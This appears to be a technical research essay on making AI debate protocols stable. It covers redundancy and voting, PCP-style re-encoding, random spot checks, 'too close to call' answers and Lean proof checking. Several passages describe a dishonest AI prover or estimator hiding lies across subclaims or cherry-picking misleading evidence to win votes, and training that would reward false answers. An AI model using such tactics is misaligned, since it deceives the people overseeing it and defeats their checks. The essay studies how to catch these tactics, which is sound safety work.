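With copies that are wrong 5% of the time and a voting gate that fails 1% of the time, the result is wrong 1.7% of the time. Further rounds of voting reduce this to about 1.03%. It can't go below 1%, because the output is never more reliable than the last gate. If the gate fails at least 1/6 of the time, voting introduces more errors than it removes, and repeated voting moves the error rate towards 50%.

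A machine must also compute something between votes. A gate that combines three different signals may be wrong if any of them is, so its error can reach ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing steps with votes. Each computing step can roughly triple the error, and the adjacent vote has to offset that increase, which is possible only if ε is below 0.73%. With gates that fail 0.41% of the time, for example, the error stays at 2% however long the computation runs.

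One large vote at the end would not have the same effect, because by then every copy might be producing noise. Gács (1986) explains that information stored anywhere during a computation decays and needs active maintenance.

The drawback of this method is the number of parts it needs. Each extra level of gates requires three copies of everything below it, so a computation 160 gates deep needs about 3^160, or 2 × 10^76, times as many parts. Von Neumann remarked that this was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

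Von Neumann's second method, multiplexing, avoids this growth. Each signal travels on a bundle of thousands of wires. The signal is a yes if at least 93% of them are active and a no if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each computing step, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and takes many small majority votes among them. If 20% of the wires are wrong and the voting gates work, one round of three-way votes reduces the error to 10.4%, a second to 3% and a third to 0.3%.

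If gates fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in fewer than one in a billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and that about 20,000 wires would be enough for nearly any practical purpose. For this method to work, the gates must fail less than 1.07% of the time.

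Larger votes can tolerate noisier gates. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, extends von Neumann's analysis to majorities of any size. With votes of five instead of three, the limit on gate noise for repeated voting rises from 1/6 (about 17%) to about 23%.

### How much redundancy a computation needs

Theorists have since shown that the necessary redundancy grows slowly with the number of gates. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) notes that noisy gates can compute any function that perfect gates can if their number increases by a logarithmic factor. A machine with a trillion gates therefore needs only about twice as much redundancy per gate as a machine with a million. Pippenger proved that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions.

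Some functions do need the logarithmic factor, including parity, the odd-or-even count from the survey example. A 1977 paper stated this result with a faulty proof, which *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks with Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) repaired. A later theorem, which also covers other unstable functions, states that a reliable circuit needs at least on the order of s log s noisy gates if there is a case in which changing any one of s inputs would change the answer.

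This is encouraging for a designer of debates. Unstable functions take only modestly more resources to compute reliably. They also don't take much longer, because von Neumann's reliable circuits are at most a constant factor deeper than noiseless ones, as Evans (1994) notes in *Information Theory and Noisy Computation*.

*Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) compares using more parts with building better ones. When the final result has to be extremely reliable, redundancy is better if the cost of a part grows faster than log(1/ε), where ε is the part's error rate. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles that logarithm, so redundancy is better if each such improvement more than doubles the part's cost. Redundancy is probably also better for human judgment, since an expert who spends twice as long on a question rarely becomes a hundred times more reliable.

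But these savings depend on letting one gate's output feed many others, as ordinary circuits do. Unger studied the stricter case of noisy formulas, where each gate has only one output wire. A debate in which every subclaim rests on its own evidence has the same branching structure. The theorem that applied von Neumann's idea to debate uses the less efficient method of copying everything at each level.

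### From votes to a stable argument

That theorem is Theorem 8.3 in the June 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if every human judgment in an argument has enough independent evidence behind it, a closely related question has a stable argument and almost always has the same answer as the original. The July 2026 version no longer contains this theorem.

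The original argument can be treated as a tree with human judgments at the bottom, such as whether a quotation matches its source. Each step above them combines up to w answers by a simple rule (all must be true, or at least one must), and there are d levels of steps. The question is s-supported if each judgment at the bottom has s independent pieces of evidence, meaning that each piece points to the right answer except with some small probability, whatever the other pieces show.

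For accuracy alone, a single round of voting at the bottom would be enough, because the logical steps in this model, unlike von Neumann's gates, never fail. If an argument rests on 1,000 judgments and each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time, voting over seven pieces per judgment keeps the chance of even one wrong judgment below 0.04%.

But a dishonest estimator can misstate probabilities at every level, which acts much like noise in every gate. A step that requires ten subclaims to be true is just as unstable even when the evidence at the bottom is excellent. The argument therefore needs a vote at each level.

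Suppose each vote has κ = 5 members and each step combines ten answers, all of which must be true. At the lowest level, a vote over five pieces of evidence replaces each judgment. At the next level, each of the ten answers comes from a vote over five copies of the step below. The copies need separate evidence, because otherwise a reason to doubt one would be a reason to doubt them all. Each original judgment therefore needs 5 × 5 = 25 pieces of evidence with two levels, 125 with three, and 3,125 with five. In general, d levels require s = κ^d pieces per judgment.

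The proof has to show that errors do not grow as answers pass up through the layers. Let n be the length of the question and ε the size of the misstatements that the argument should withstand. The proof shows that if every answer entering a layer has a probability of error below ε/(4n), so does every answer leaving it.

It does so with two standard tools. The Chernoff bound limits the chance that a vote goes wrong. If each of κ independent members is wrong with probability p, where p is below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most

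(4p(1 − p))^(κ/2).

The chance that a single vote goes wrong falls exponentially as κ grows, so a moderate κ brings it below ε/(4nw). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the step's w votes goes wrong is then at most w × ε/(4nw) = ε/(4n). The step's conclusion is thus as reliable as the answers that went into it, and the same reasoning applies at the next level.

Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. Without voting, a step that needs ten true answers fails 9.6% of the time. Two levels of such steps fail 63% of the time, and three levels fail almost always. If each answer is instead decided by a vote over five pieces of evidence, each vote fails about 0.001% of the time and each step about 0.01%, so after one level the argument is already more reliable than its evidence.

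Stability follows from a similar calculation. If the estimator shifts each probability by up to ε, each answer is wrong with probability below 3ε/2, including the small error already there. The proof uses a κ large enough that a vote still fails with probability at most ε/(2w), so the whole step fails with probability at most ε/2 and passes at most half of the estimator's error up the tree.

The votes also make it harder for a dishonest estimator to hide a lie by spreading doubt over the subclaims. Suppose the main claim is true and the estimator gives it a probability of only 50%. This table shows how much doubt each subclaim must then carry if the estimator spreads it evenly and treats the subclaims as independent:

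| Level below the main claim | Ten subclaims, no votes | Ten votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 points | 21 points |
| 2 | 0.7 points | 14 points |
| 3 | 0.07 points | 12 points |

Voting keeps the lie from falling below about 11 points, so the judge finds a substantial error in the final check at any depth. Without votes, the lie soon becomes too small to punish. This result requires that the estimator's errors cannot line up, which the 2025 definition of stability effectively guaranteed. The current parameter ρ allows for the worst arrangement of errors, and by that measure voting brings no improvement.

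### Evidence and computing costs

The theorem assumes that the evidence is available, but someone has to find it. Software is the most favourable case because tests are easy to write and fairly easy to vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in code review, a prover can supply many tests of the same behaviour, which together are convincing even if the estimator is uncertain about each one.

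Most judgments don't have that much independent evidence behind them. A clinical trial may have thousands of patients, but it is hard to imagine 125 independent reasons to believe that a clerk coded one patient's outcome correctly. Von Neumann could add redundancy by using more vacuum tubes, but evidence about a past event is limited to the traces it left.

A designer can reduce the amount of evidence by using fewer levels, but each step must then combine more answers. This increases the estimator's work, because it must process every combination of answers in a round. Voting also raises the number of subclaims from w to q = w × κ. In the 2025 analysis, the estimator's work grew in proportion to q × 2^(2q).

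The next table applies these formulas to an argument that rests on about 1,000 human judgments, with votes of five throughout.

| Answers combined per step | Levels | Pieces of evidence per judgment | Subclaims per round | q × 2^(2q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9,765,625 | 10 | 10^7 |
| 4 | 5 | 3,125 | 20 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 3 | 125 | 50 | 6 × 10^31 |
| 32 | 2 | 25 | 160 | 3 × 10^98 |

Narrow steps require millions of pieces of evidence for a single judgment, and wide steps require more computation than anyone will ever have. The row with four answers per step is perhaps the least bad, but it still needs about 3.2 million pieces of evidence in all.

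The proof itself is further from practice. Its steps each combine on the order of (8/ε)^c answers, where n^c is the size of the full argument. Even with c = 1 and ε = 1%, that is about 800 answers per step before any votes. The theorem is about what happens as questions get longer, so a constant of 800 doesn't affect it, but a real estimator can't handle 2^800 combinations of answers.

The theorem is best read as showing that stable arguments exist when evidence is plentiful. A practical design would probably put votes only where an argument is most fragile. If only one level of a three-level argument uses votes, each judgment needs 5 pieces of evidence instead of 125. The designer would then have to show that the other two levels are stable without votes.

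### A condition for usefulness becomes a condition for safety

Prover-estimator debate remains sound even when an argument is unstable, but only for the question being debated. The votes change that question.

The people running the debate want to know whether a claim is true, but after the construction the debaters argue about whether the evidence for it wins a particular series of votes. The answers to these two questions differ with probability at most ε/(4n) if the original question is s-supported. Otherwise, they have no guaranteed relation.

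Suppose the claim is that a study's analysis is sound, and the prover supplies 125 checks of one crucial figure. All 125 use the same data file, which contains an error. Every vote supports the figure, so the correct answer to the new question is yes. A prover that answers yes can defend every subclaim and receives the honest prover's full reward. An estimator that suspects the file gains nothing by objecting, because the prover has described the results of the checks accurately. Training on such debates teaches the prover to give the wrong answer to the question people cared about.

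Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2025 version. A designer who uses this theorem to obtain stability needs the support to be real for the protocol to be safe, not just useful. Wrongly assuming that a question is s-supported may reward false answers, whereas wrongly assuming that it has a stable argument loses some honest ones.

The prover's freedom to choose evidence adds to the risk. Suppose 2,000 relevant pieces exist and 10% of them are misleading. A random sample of 125 would contain about 12 misleading pieces, which would rarely change the outcome. But a prover that can recognise the misleading pieces has 200 to choose from. Three out of five is a majority at each of the three levels, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 well-placed pieces are enough to make a false judgment count as true. To prevent this, the designer would have to fix the evidence before the debate or draw it at random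 from a pool that the prover did not assemble.

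## Re-encoding an argument so that an error shows up in many places

Voting over several pieces of evidence works only if the evidence exists, and for many judgments it doesn't. Re-encoding adds redundancy without new evidence. The prover rewrites the argument so that every step influences almost every part of the new version, while the answer to the question stays the same. If one step is wrong, the new version is wrong nearly everywhere, so a judge who checks a few random places will probably notice.

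### Spreading four values over 10,201 points

The basic tool is the multilinear extension. Suppose an argument has four steps, and we write 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. We put the four values at the corners of a square, so that each has coordinates x and y that are either 0 or 1:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Exactly one formula without higher powers of x or y matches all four values:

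F(x, y) = 1 × (1 − x)(1 − y) + 0 × (1 − x)y + 1 × x(1 − y) + 1 × xy = 1 − y + xy.

Each of the four products equals 1 at its own corner and 0 at the other three.

The formula also works for other values of x and y. We let both run from 0 to 100 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Since 101 is prime, we can still divide by anything except zero, so these numbers form a field of 101 elements. The formula extends the four values to 101 × 101 = 10,201. At (3, 5), for example, F is 1 − 5 + 15 = 11.

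If a dishonest prover changes the 0 to a 1, the formula gives 1 everywhere. The difference between the two formulas is (1 − x)y, which is zero only if x = 1 or y = 0. That happens at 201 of the 10,201 points, so the extended lists differ in 98% of places, compared with one in four for the original lists.

With two variables, any two different formulas of this kind agree on at most 2 in every 101 points. A list of about a million values needs 20 variables, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and the limit rises to 20 in every 101. Changing one value in the list changes about 82% of the extension, or more than 99.99% with a prime near one million instead of 101.

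The judge can test whether the prover's table fits together without having a correct version to compare it with. The entries along any row or column must lie on a straight line. At x = 3, for instance, they run 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Altering a few entries breaks this pattern. If the prover instead alters the whole table consistently, they have committed to a different set of four original values, which must then pass the judge's other checks.

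### The PCP theorem

The theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs, applies this idea to whole proofs. Its central theorem comes from two 1992 papers by Arora, Safra, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy. The theorem is easiest to state for 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables satisfies every clause in the formula. Each clause has at most three variables, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Any claim with an efficiently checkable proof translates into such a formula. The choice of values serves as the proof, and each clause is a check that reads at most three of its bits.

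A false claim may fail only one check. Some formulas have a million clauses, and the best choice satisfies 999,999 of them. The PCP theorem gives a constant δ above zero and an efficient procedure that turns any formula into a new one, with two guarantees:

- If some choice satisfies every clause of the old formula, some choice satisfies every clause of the new one.
- If no choice satisfies every clause of the old formula, every choice fails at least a share δ of the clauses of the new one.

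The procedure therefore turns an ordinary question into a gap version with the same answer. No case can fall inside the gap, because the best choice for the new formula fails either none of the clauses or at least a share δ of them.

The next table shows how likely a judge is to find a failed check by testing clauses at random, if δ is 1%:

| Random checks | One failure in a million | Failures in 1% of checks |
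|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.996% |

Five hundred checks read at most 1,500 bits, however long the proof is. The judge learns that the argument contains an error, but not necessarily where it was in the original.

### How the gap grows

The original proof of the theorem is notoriously hard. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow admits to giving up on fully understanding it. Fortnow's best-known example of a later, better proof is Irit Dinur's, published in 2007.

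Dinur treats the checks as a network. Each node holds a small piece of the proof, and each link is a check on the two pieces it joins. Any proof of a false claim fails at least one check, so with a million checks the gap starts at one in a million or more. Dinur then enlarges the gap in rounds.

A round begins by adding links, so that no cluster of failed checks is cut off from the rest of the network. Each node then gets a longer label listing values for every node within t steps, and each new check follows a path of about t links. The new check fails if the labels along the path disagree or violate an old check. While failures are rare, a path of t links is up to t times as likely as a single link to include one. Dinur proved that the gap grows by a factor of at least a constant times √t.

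The labels are now too long for a check that should read only a few bits. The round therefore ends by encoding each label, much as the multilinear extension encodes a list, and replacing each long check with several short ones. This loses part of the gain, as does adding the links, but a large enough t makes up for both losses. Each round at least doubles the gap until it reaches a fixed constant.

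Fourteen doublings raise a gap of one in a million to 1.6%, and about log n rounds are enough for a proof of size n. Each round also multiplies the size of the proof by a constant. If that constant were 10, the final size would grow roughly as n^4.3. This is considered efficient in theory, but a million checks would become 10^20 after fourteen rounds.

Dinur also gave a much shorter encoding. It needs far fewer rounds because it starts from an earlier construction that already has a fairly large gap. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) state in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that this encoding turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into one with on the order of (n + m) × log^c(n + m) clauses, for some constant c.

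### What the gap does to ρ

A conjunction of a million true checks has a ρ of 1,000,000. Suppose the re-encoded argument also has a million checks, and that a false claim must fail at least 1% of them. The prover then only has to defend the claim that fewer than 0.5% of the checks fail, instead of the claim that every check passes.

If the original claim is true, an honest prover can supply a proof that passes every check. An opponent must overturn at least 5,000 results to change the verdict. If the opponent picks 5,000 at random, each result has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 1/0.005 = 200. Because ρ depends only on the share of results overturned, it would still be 200 with a trillion checks. The opposing case is even more stable. If 1% of the checks on a written proof fail, someone who says so loses only if more than half of those failures are false alarms, so ρ is about 2.

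The prover can lower ρ further, from 200, by bundling checks so that a bundle fails if any check in it fails. When 1% of single checks fail, about 63% of random bundles of 100 checks fail. A threshold at half that figure gives a ρ of about 3.2. The judge must check each bundle directly, because splitting it into its 100 checks would reintroduce a conjunction with a ρ of 100.

The encoded argument doesn't fit into prover-estimator debate as it stands. In the 2026 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator's work grows as q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which rules out a round with a million subclaims. The judge can pick checks at random instead.

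### Why a low ρ makes spot checks work

Random checks are useful for every stable argument, even if no one has re-encoded it. Fractional block sensitivity gives ρ by putting weights on verdict-changing sets, the sets of subclaims whose joint failure would change the verdict. A second calculation puts weights on the subclaims instead, and makes the sum of all weights as small as possible while keeping the total in each verdict-changing set at 1 or more.

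*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that the two calculations are dual linear programs, so this smallest sum is also ρ. Dividing the weights from the second calculation by ρ gives a probability distribution under which every verdict-changing set has probability at least 1/ρ. A judge who draws one subclaim from this distribution and checks it therefore has at least that chance of catching any verdict-changing set of errors.

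For example, suppose an agreement is valid if the signature is genuine and at least two of three witnesses confirm its terms. All four subclaims are true. Either a forged signature or two false witnesses would change the verdict. The best weights are 1 for the signature and 1/2 for each witness, so ρ is 2.5. The judge should therefore check the signature with probability 40% and each witness with probability 20%. This gives the judge a 40% chance of catching a forged signature and the same chance of catching a pair of false witnesses. If the judge chose among the four subclaims with equal probability, they would miss a forged signature three times out of four.

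An opponent can't improve on this. An opponent who forges the signature 40% of the time and corrupts each of the three pairs of witnesses 20% of the time always changes the verdict, and makes each subclaim wrong exactly 40% of the time. The ratio is again 2.5.

*Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) traces the calculation with weights on subclaims to work by Tal and by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to constant factors, the calculation matches an earlier idea of Scott Aaronson's, in which a verifier makes a few random queries to confirm that an input is the one claimed. The equality also holds when a verdict is a probability instead of a yes or no. For that case, *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) shows that ρ is at most π²/4 × d² if a polynomial of degree d in the subclaims computes the verdict. A designer could use this bound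 directly, since it means that a rule of degree 3 has a ρ of at most about 22, however many subclaims it combines.

In a debate, the prover first states an answer to every subclaim. If those answers lead to the wrong verdict, the false ones form a verdict-changing set. A random draw from the right distribution then has at least a 1/ρ chance of hitting a false answer, and that subclaim becomes the next topic. Over d levels, the judge has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false claim that can be checked directly, or 1 in 64 for three levels with a ρ of 4. No second debater has to know where the flaw is, but the judge must refuse answers that would make ρ high. Repeating the draw until it succeeds takes on the order of ρ^d questions, which Li and colleagues proved unavoidable.

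### Irving's objection

Irving wrote in a 2025 comment under the post on prover-estimator debate that an argument must be stable, compact (of manageable size) and provable. Stability alone hardly seems to restrict anything if re-encoding can make a million-part conjunction stable. Without provability, Irving wrote, one could do "silly things" such as moving a problem to its multilinear extension, which always supplies plenty of independent evidence to turn into stability.

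The four-value example shows where this evidence comes from. Suppose we want the value of F at the corner (0, 1) without looking it up. Along any straight line through that corner, F is at most quadratic, so its values at three other points on the line determine it. One, two and three steps along the diagonal are the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), where F is 1, 4 and 9. For a quadratic, the value at the start is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third, so here it is 3 − 12 + 9 = 0, which is correct.

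The 102 lines through the corner have no other point in common. If 1% of the entries in the table are wrong, a random line gives the wrong value at most about 3% of the time, and a vote over several lines is almost always right. Every value in every argument gets this support, including values that previously had only one piece of evidence.

However, the entries can be hard to compute, because each is a weighted sum over all the original values. For example, in a field of 101 elements, 51 acts as one half, because twice 51 is 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. F(51, 51) is therefore the average of the four original values, which is three quarters. In this field, three quarters is 26, because four times 26 is 104, which leaves a remainder of 3. Anyone who can compute this entry for a longer list can count how many of its values are 1, modulo 101.

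Counting can be far harder than answering each question separately. A debater can quickly check any single choice of values for a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables. But there are 2^100 choices, and adding up their contributions at a billion billion per second would take about 40,000 years. Faster counting methods exist, but no known method is practical for all large formulas. A debater may therefore be able to answer every original subclaim but not the new ones.

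### When the whole proof is written out

The strength of the objection depends on the size of the argument. Suppose the prover has recorded a million-step computation in full. Its multilinear extension over 101 elements has about 10^40 points, too many to write down, but the prover can compute any one of them with a few million multiplications. Dinur's shorter encoding can be written out completely. The prover can then answer every question about the encoded proof, so provability holds and Irving's objection no longer applies.

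But the prover has had to write out the whole argument, which is also the main drawback of doubly-efficient debate.

More seriously, the encoding protects only steps that follow written rules. Suppose a contract is sound if all 100 of its passages are sound, and one passage is ambiguous. The prover writes "sound" 100 times and encodes the list perfectly. Every mechanical check passes, because the list is consistent and leads to the stated conclusion. A person has to read the ambiguous passage to find the error, and a judge who picks one passage at random has a 1% chance of picking that one. The many lines through a point in the extension don't help, since they all reproduce the prover's original entry.

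In complexity theory, an oracle is a source of answers that one can query but not inspect, and debate theorists model human judgment as an oracle. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow points out that the proof that a single prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE does not carry over to oracles. That proof depends on extending a computation to a polynomial. Fortnow cites a recent construction of an oracle under which some problems that quantum computers solve efficiently have no such interactive proof, although all of those problems have one without an oracle. Debate faces a similar obstacle, since nobody has a formula for human judgment that would extend to the other points of the field.

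Re-encoding therefore suits a long calculation that starts from a few solid facts, but it does little for an argument that depends on many separate human judgments.

### When the proof is too large to write

Recursive debate was meant for arguments that no one could write out. An honest prover may know from a general test that every subclaim is true, as in the example of the large prime number.

After re-encoding, the judge may instead ask for a weighted sum over 2^100 steps. The prover's general test may not help with that, and the completeness guarantee no longer applies. Dishonesty would still give no advantage, but honest provers would lose debates they should win.

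One exception is when the value at each point is a product of 100 factors, one for each coordinate. The multilinear extension is then the same kind of product, and the prover can compute any entry with about 100 multiplications. So provability depends on an argument's structure as well as its size. Irving's condition rules out cases where the extension offers support in principle but no debater could produce it.

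### A wide gap can still leave a hard question

A gap makes a proof easier to check, but it may not make one easier to find. The classic example is again 3-SAT, with three different variables in every clause. A random choice of values fails a given clause one time in eight, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish fully satisfiable formulas from those where no choice satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses, so an efficient method for doing this would yield one for every problem in NP.

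The gap here is almost 12.5 percentage points, so a threshold halfway across it gives a ρ of about 16. If someone supplies a choice of values, 35 random checks will expose a false claim about 99% of the time. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of formula apart without such a choice.

A theorem from 2026 involves an even wider gap. It concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns modulo a large prime. If some solution satisfies all of the equations, one is easy to find, because choosing a value for one unknown determines the values of those connected to it. Subhash Khot's unique games conjecture states that if the best solution satisfies only 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard. OpenAI proved the conjecture with AI, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast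 about the Topic*, reproduces a summary by Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem since about 2009. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) gives the exact form: for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, an efficient procedure turns satisfiable formulas into systems where some solution satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations, and unsatisfiable formulas into systems where no solution satisfies more than a fraction δ.

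### What the 2026 refutation removed

These results establish hardness assuming P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with efficiently checkable proofs have no efficient algorithm. Many sharper results relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

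On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this for large enough n. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in its running time grows as n × log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying choices. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model.

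The refutation also disproves a gap form of the hypothesis. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) defines this form as the claim that no algorithm whose running time has an exponent growing more slowly than n can tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those where every assignment of truth values leaves at least some fixed share of the clauses unsatisfied. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly within that time can tell them apart.

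Lower bounds on running times that relied on either hypothesis no longer have a proof, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The PCP theorem, Håstad's result, the unique games theorem and the guarantees of prover-estimator debate are unaffected, because none of them assumed ETH.

Brunner and colleagues recover many of the lost bounds, in slightly weaker form, from the older satisfiability hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms whose running time is at most exponential in n^c for some c below 1, such as 0.99, where n is the input length. The new algorithms are slower, so they do not contradict it. Combined with Dinur's shorter encoding, the hypothesis implies that the gap version of 3-SAT is still nearly as hard as ETH had suggested.

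The refutation has not made 3-SAT easier to solve in practice so far. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

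## Declining the question or settling it by other means

Some judgments have little independent evidence behind them and follow no written rules an encoding could protect. If an answer depends on every one of many such judgments, it may be better not to force a yes or no out of a debate.

### A third answer

The simplest way to decline is to allow a third answer, "too close to call", which is a definite claim about the evidence and can be wrong. In a promise problem, the judge instead accepts either yes or no in borderline cases, so a reader can't tell which answers were arbitrary.

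The third answer means "keep looking" in the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Suppose a judge wants to tell a large literature in which 60% of the papers support a claim from one in which 40% do. The judge draws papers at random until the supporting papers either lead or trail the rest by 12, then answers yes if they lead and no if they trail. The answer is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the judge reads 59 papers on average. A test that fixes the number of papers in advance needs about 130 for similar accuracy.

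Engineers give classifiers a similar "reject option", which passes hard cases to a person. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. If a wrong answer costs £100 and a human check costs £10, the program should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. At exactly 90%, answering also costs £10 on average, so making the wrong choice near that threshold adds almost nothing to the average cost.

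The line matters more in a debate, where the judge has to decide whether the answer was correct.

### Two edges instead of one

In *Buridan's Principle* (2016), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that no one can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision about a continuous quantity within a fixed time. The title refers to the donkey that starves halfway between two piles of hay. Giving the donkey a third option doesn't help, because choosing between "left" and "undecided" is also a discrete decision.

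Counting votes raises a similar, though not identical, problem. In notes on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a 2008 New York Times article in which Charles Seife proposed settling very close elections by coin toss, to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. Lamport thought the scheme had an obvious flaw, because if a coin decides every election with a margin of 100 votes or fewer, lawyers will argue about whether the margin was 100 or 101. One ballot can then change a candidate's chance of winning by 50 percentage points instead of 100, but it can do so at two margins instead of one.

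Wald's test continues until one answer has a large enough lead, so misreading the last paper usually doesn't change the answer. Suppose the judge misreads the paper that completes the lead of 12, and the true lead is 10. Even if the literature is evenly split, a judge who had read that paper correctly and carried on would still have reached yes 92% of the time. But the test can take very long. To tell 51% from 49% with the same accuracy, the lead must reach 115, which takes about 13,000 papers on average when the literature is evenly split.

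A debate protocol can soften the edges more cheaply by letting neighbouring answers overlap. Take the 99 papers again. With sharp edges, the correct answer might be yes from 60 supporters upwards, "too close" from 40 to 59, and no below 40. With overlapping answers, the judge could accept yes from 55 upwards, "too close" from 35 to 64, and no up to 44. The prover then gives whichever acceptable answer is easier to defend:

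| Supporting papers | Sharp edges | Overlapping answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | too close, ρ = 9.4 | too close, ρ = 6.4 |
| 55 | too close, ρ = 12 | too close, ρ = 7.0 |
| 59 | too close, ρ = 43 | too close, ρ = 9.0 |
| 60 | yes, ρ = 60 | yes, ρ = 10 |
| 66 | yes, ρ = 9.4 | yes, ρ = 5.5 |

When answers overlap, ρ never exceeds 10, however many supporters there are. A "too close" answer is harder to defend than you would expect from its distance from the edges, because an opponent can attack it from both directions and the two sensitivities add up.

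Because the answers overlap, a system can still favour one answer over another, but only when the two are neighbours. Yes and no are never both acceptable for the same literature, and a yes always means that a majority of the papers support the claim.

Whether the third answer is useful depends on what people can do with it. A drug regulator can ask for another trial, but someone who must act today still has to choose between the other two answers, so the original boundary between them returns.

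### What a debate does with an unstable argument

In prover-estimator debate, the prover must answer the main question yes or no. If the only available argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat that argument whether or not the conclusion is true. In the successor protocol by Li and colleagues, a prover who relies on an argument that is too sensitive loses outright.

Losing a debate is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is false, because the claim may be true but have no argument that the protocol accepts. A verdict of "too close to call" at least gives some information about the evidence.

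Trainers can see when this happens on a large scale. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training has not succeeded if the prover's average reward stays below the minimum guaranteed to an honest prover with suitable arguments. But trainers can't tell from the average which questions caused the shortfall.

When a debate can't handle a question, the method is less useful but no less safe. People may still want an answer, though. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to check in a debate. An AI system that makes such decisions anyway needs some other form of supervision, or its users have to trust what it learned from its training data. The guarantee for debate doesn't cover what people do with the questions it couldn't handle.

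### Sending exact claims to a proof checker

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the relevant problems either depend precisely on every subclaim, as mathematical proofs do, or rest on a lot of noisy evidence, as most empirical science does. They suggest that a future protocol could require debaters to prove every mathematical subclaim in Lean, with debate used for the rest.

A long proof is as unstable as an argument can be, but ρ matters only because a human judge can check very few of the steps. The proof assistant Lean checks every step mechanically, so almost no errors remain for ρ to multiply.

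Formal proof in Lean would settle the factoring example. Barnes and Christiano note that each debater can say some step in the other's argument must be wrong, without knowing which. With Lean, the debaters are no longer in the same position, because the honest one can formally prove that the number has factors, while the dishonest one can't prove that it has none.

OpenAI's 2026 proof of the unique games conjecture is an extreme example of this. Lean has verified the proof, so no one has to trust the AI system that found it or search a long argument for an error.

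A person still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the conjecture people cared about. The conjecture concerns systems in which some solution satisfies nearly all the equations. If someone had written "half" instead of "nearly all", the formal statement would have been close to a result theorists proved in 2018, and Lean would also have accepted a proof of it. Reading one statement is far easier than reading the whole proof, but it takes expertise.

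People also have to judge what a theorem means in practice. For example, a proof that the new 3-SAT algorithm beats exhaustive search on large enough inputs doesn't show that the algorithm is useful on formulas small enough for a computer to store.

Most arguments outside mathematics mix both kinds of claim. In the code review, a debater could prove in Lean that a function returns the right value if the library behaves as documented, but someone has to check the production machine to find out which version of the library it is running. In the physics problems that Barnes and Christiano used, Lean could check the algebra but not whether it is reasonable to ignore friction.

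Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, of which 90 are mathematical and 10 are human judgments. If a single theorem covers all 90, a person has to check the 10 judgments and one translation into Lean, so ρ falls from 100 to 11. If the debaters formalise the 90 steps one by one, a person has to check 90 translations as well as the 10 judgments, so ρ stays at 100. Formalisation therefore helps most when a single theorem with a short statement covers all the mathematical steps.

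### Barnes's objection

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but maintained that rejecting dishonest arguments was never the hard part.

Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that lets people learn anything a model knows. If the model can efficiently find the right answer, the mechanism should favour that answer, using only a manageable number of human judgments. A protocol that rejects large, unstable honest arguments along with obfuscated ones is safe, but its users still don't learn what the model knows.

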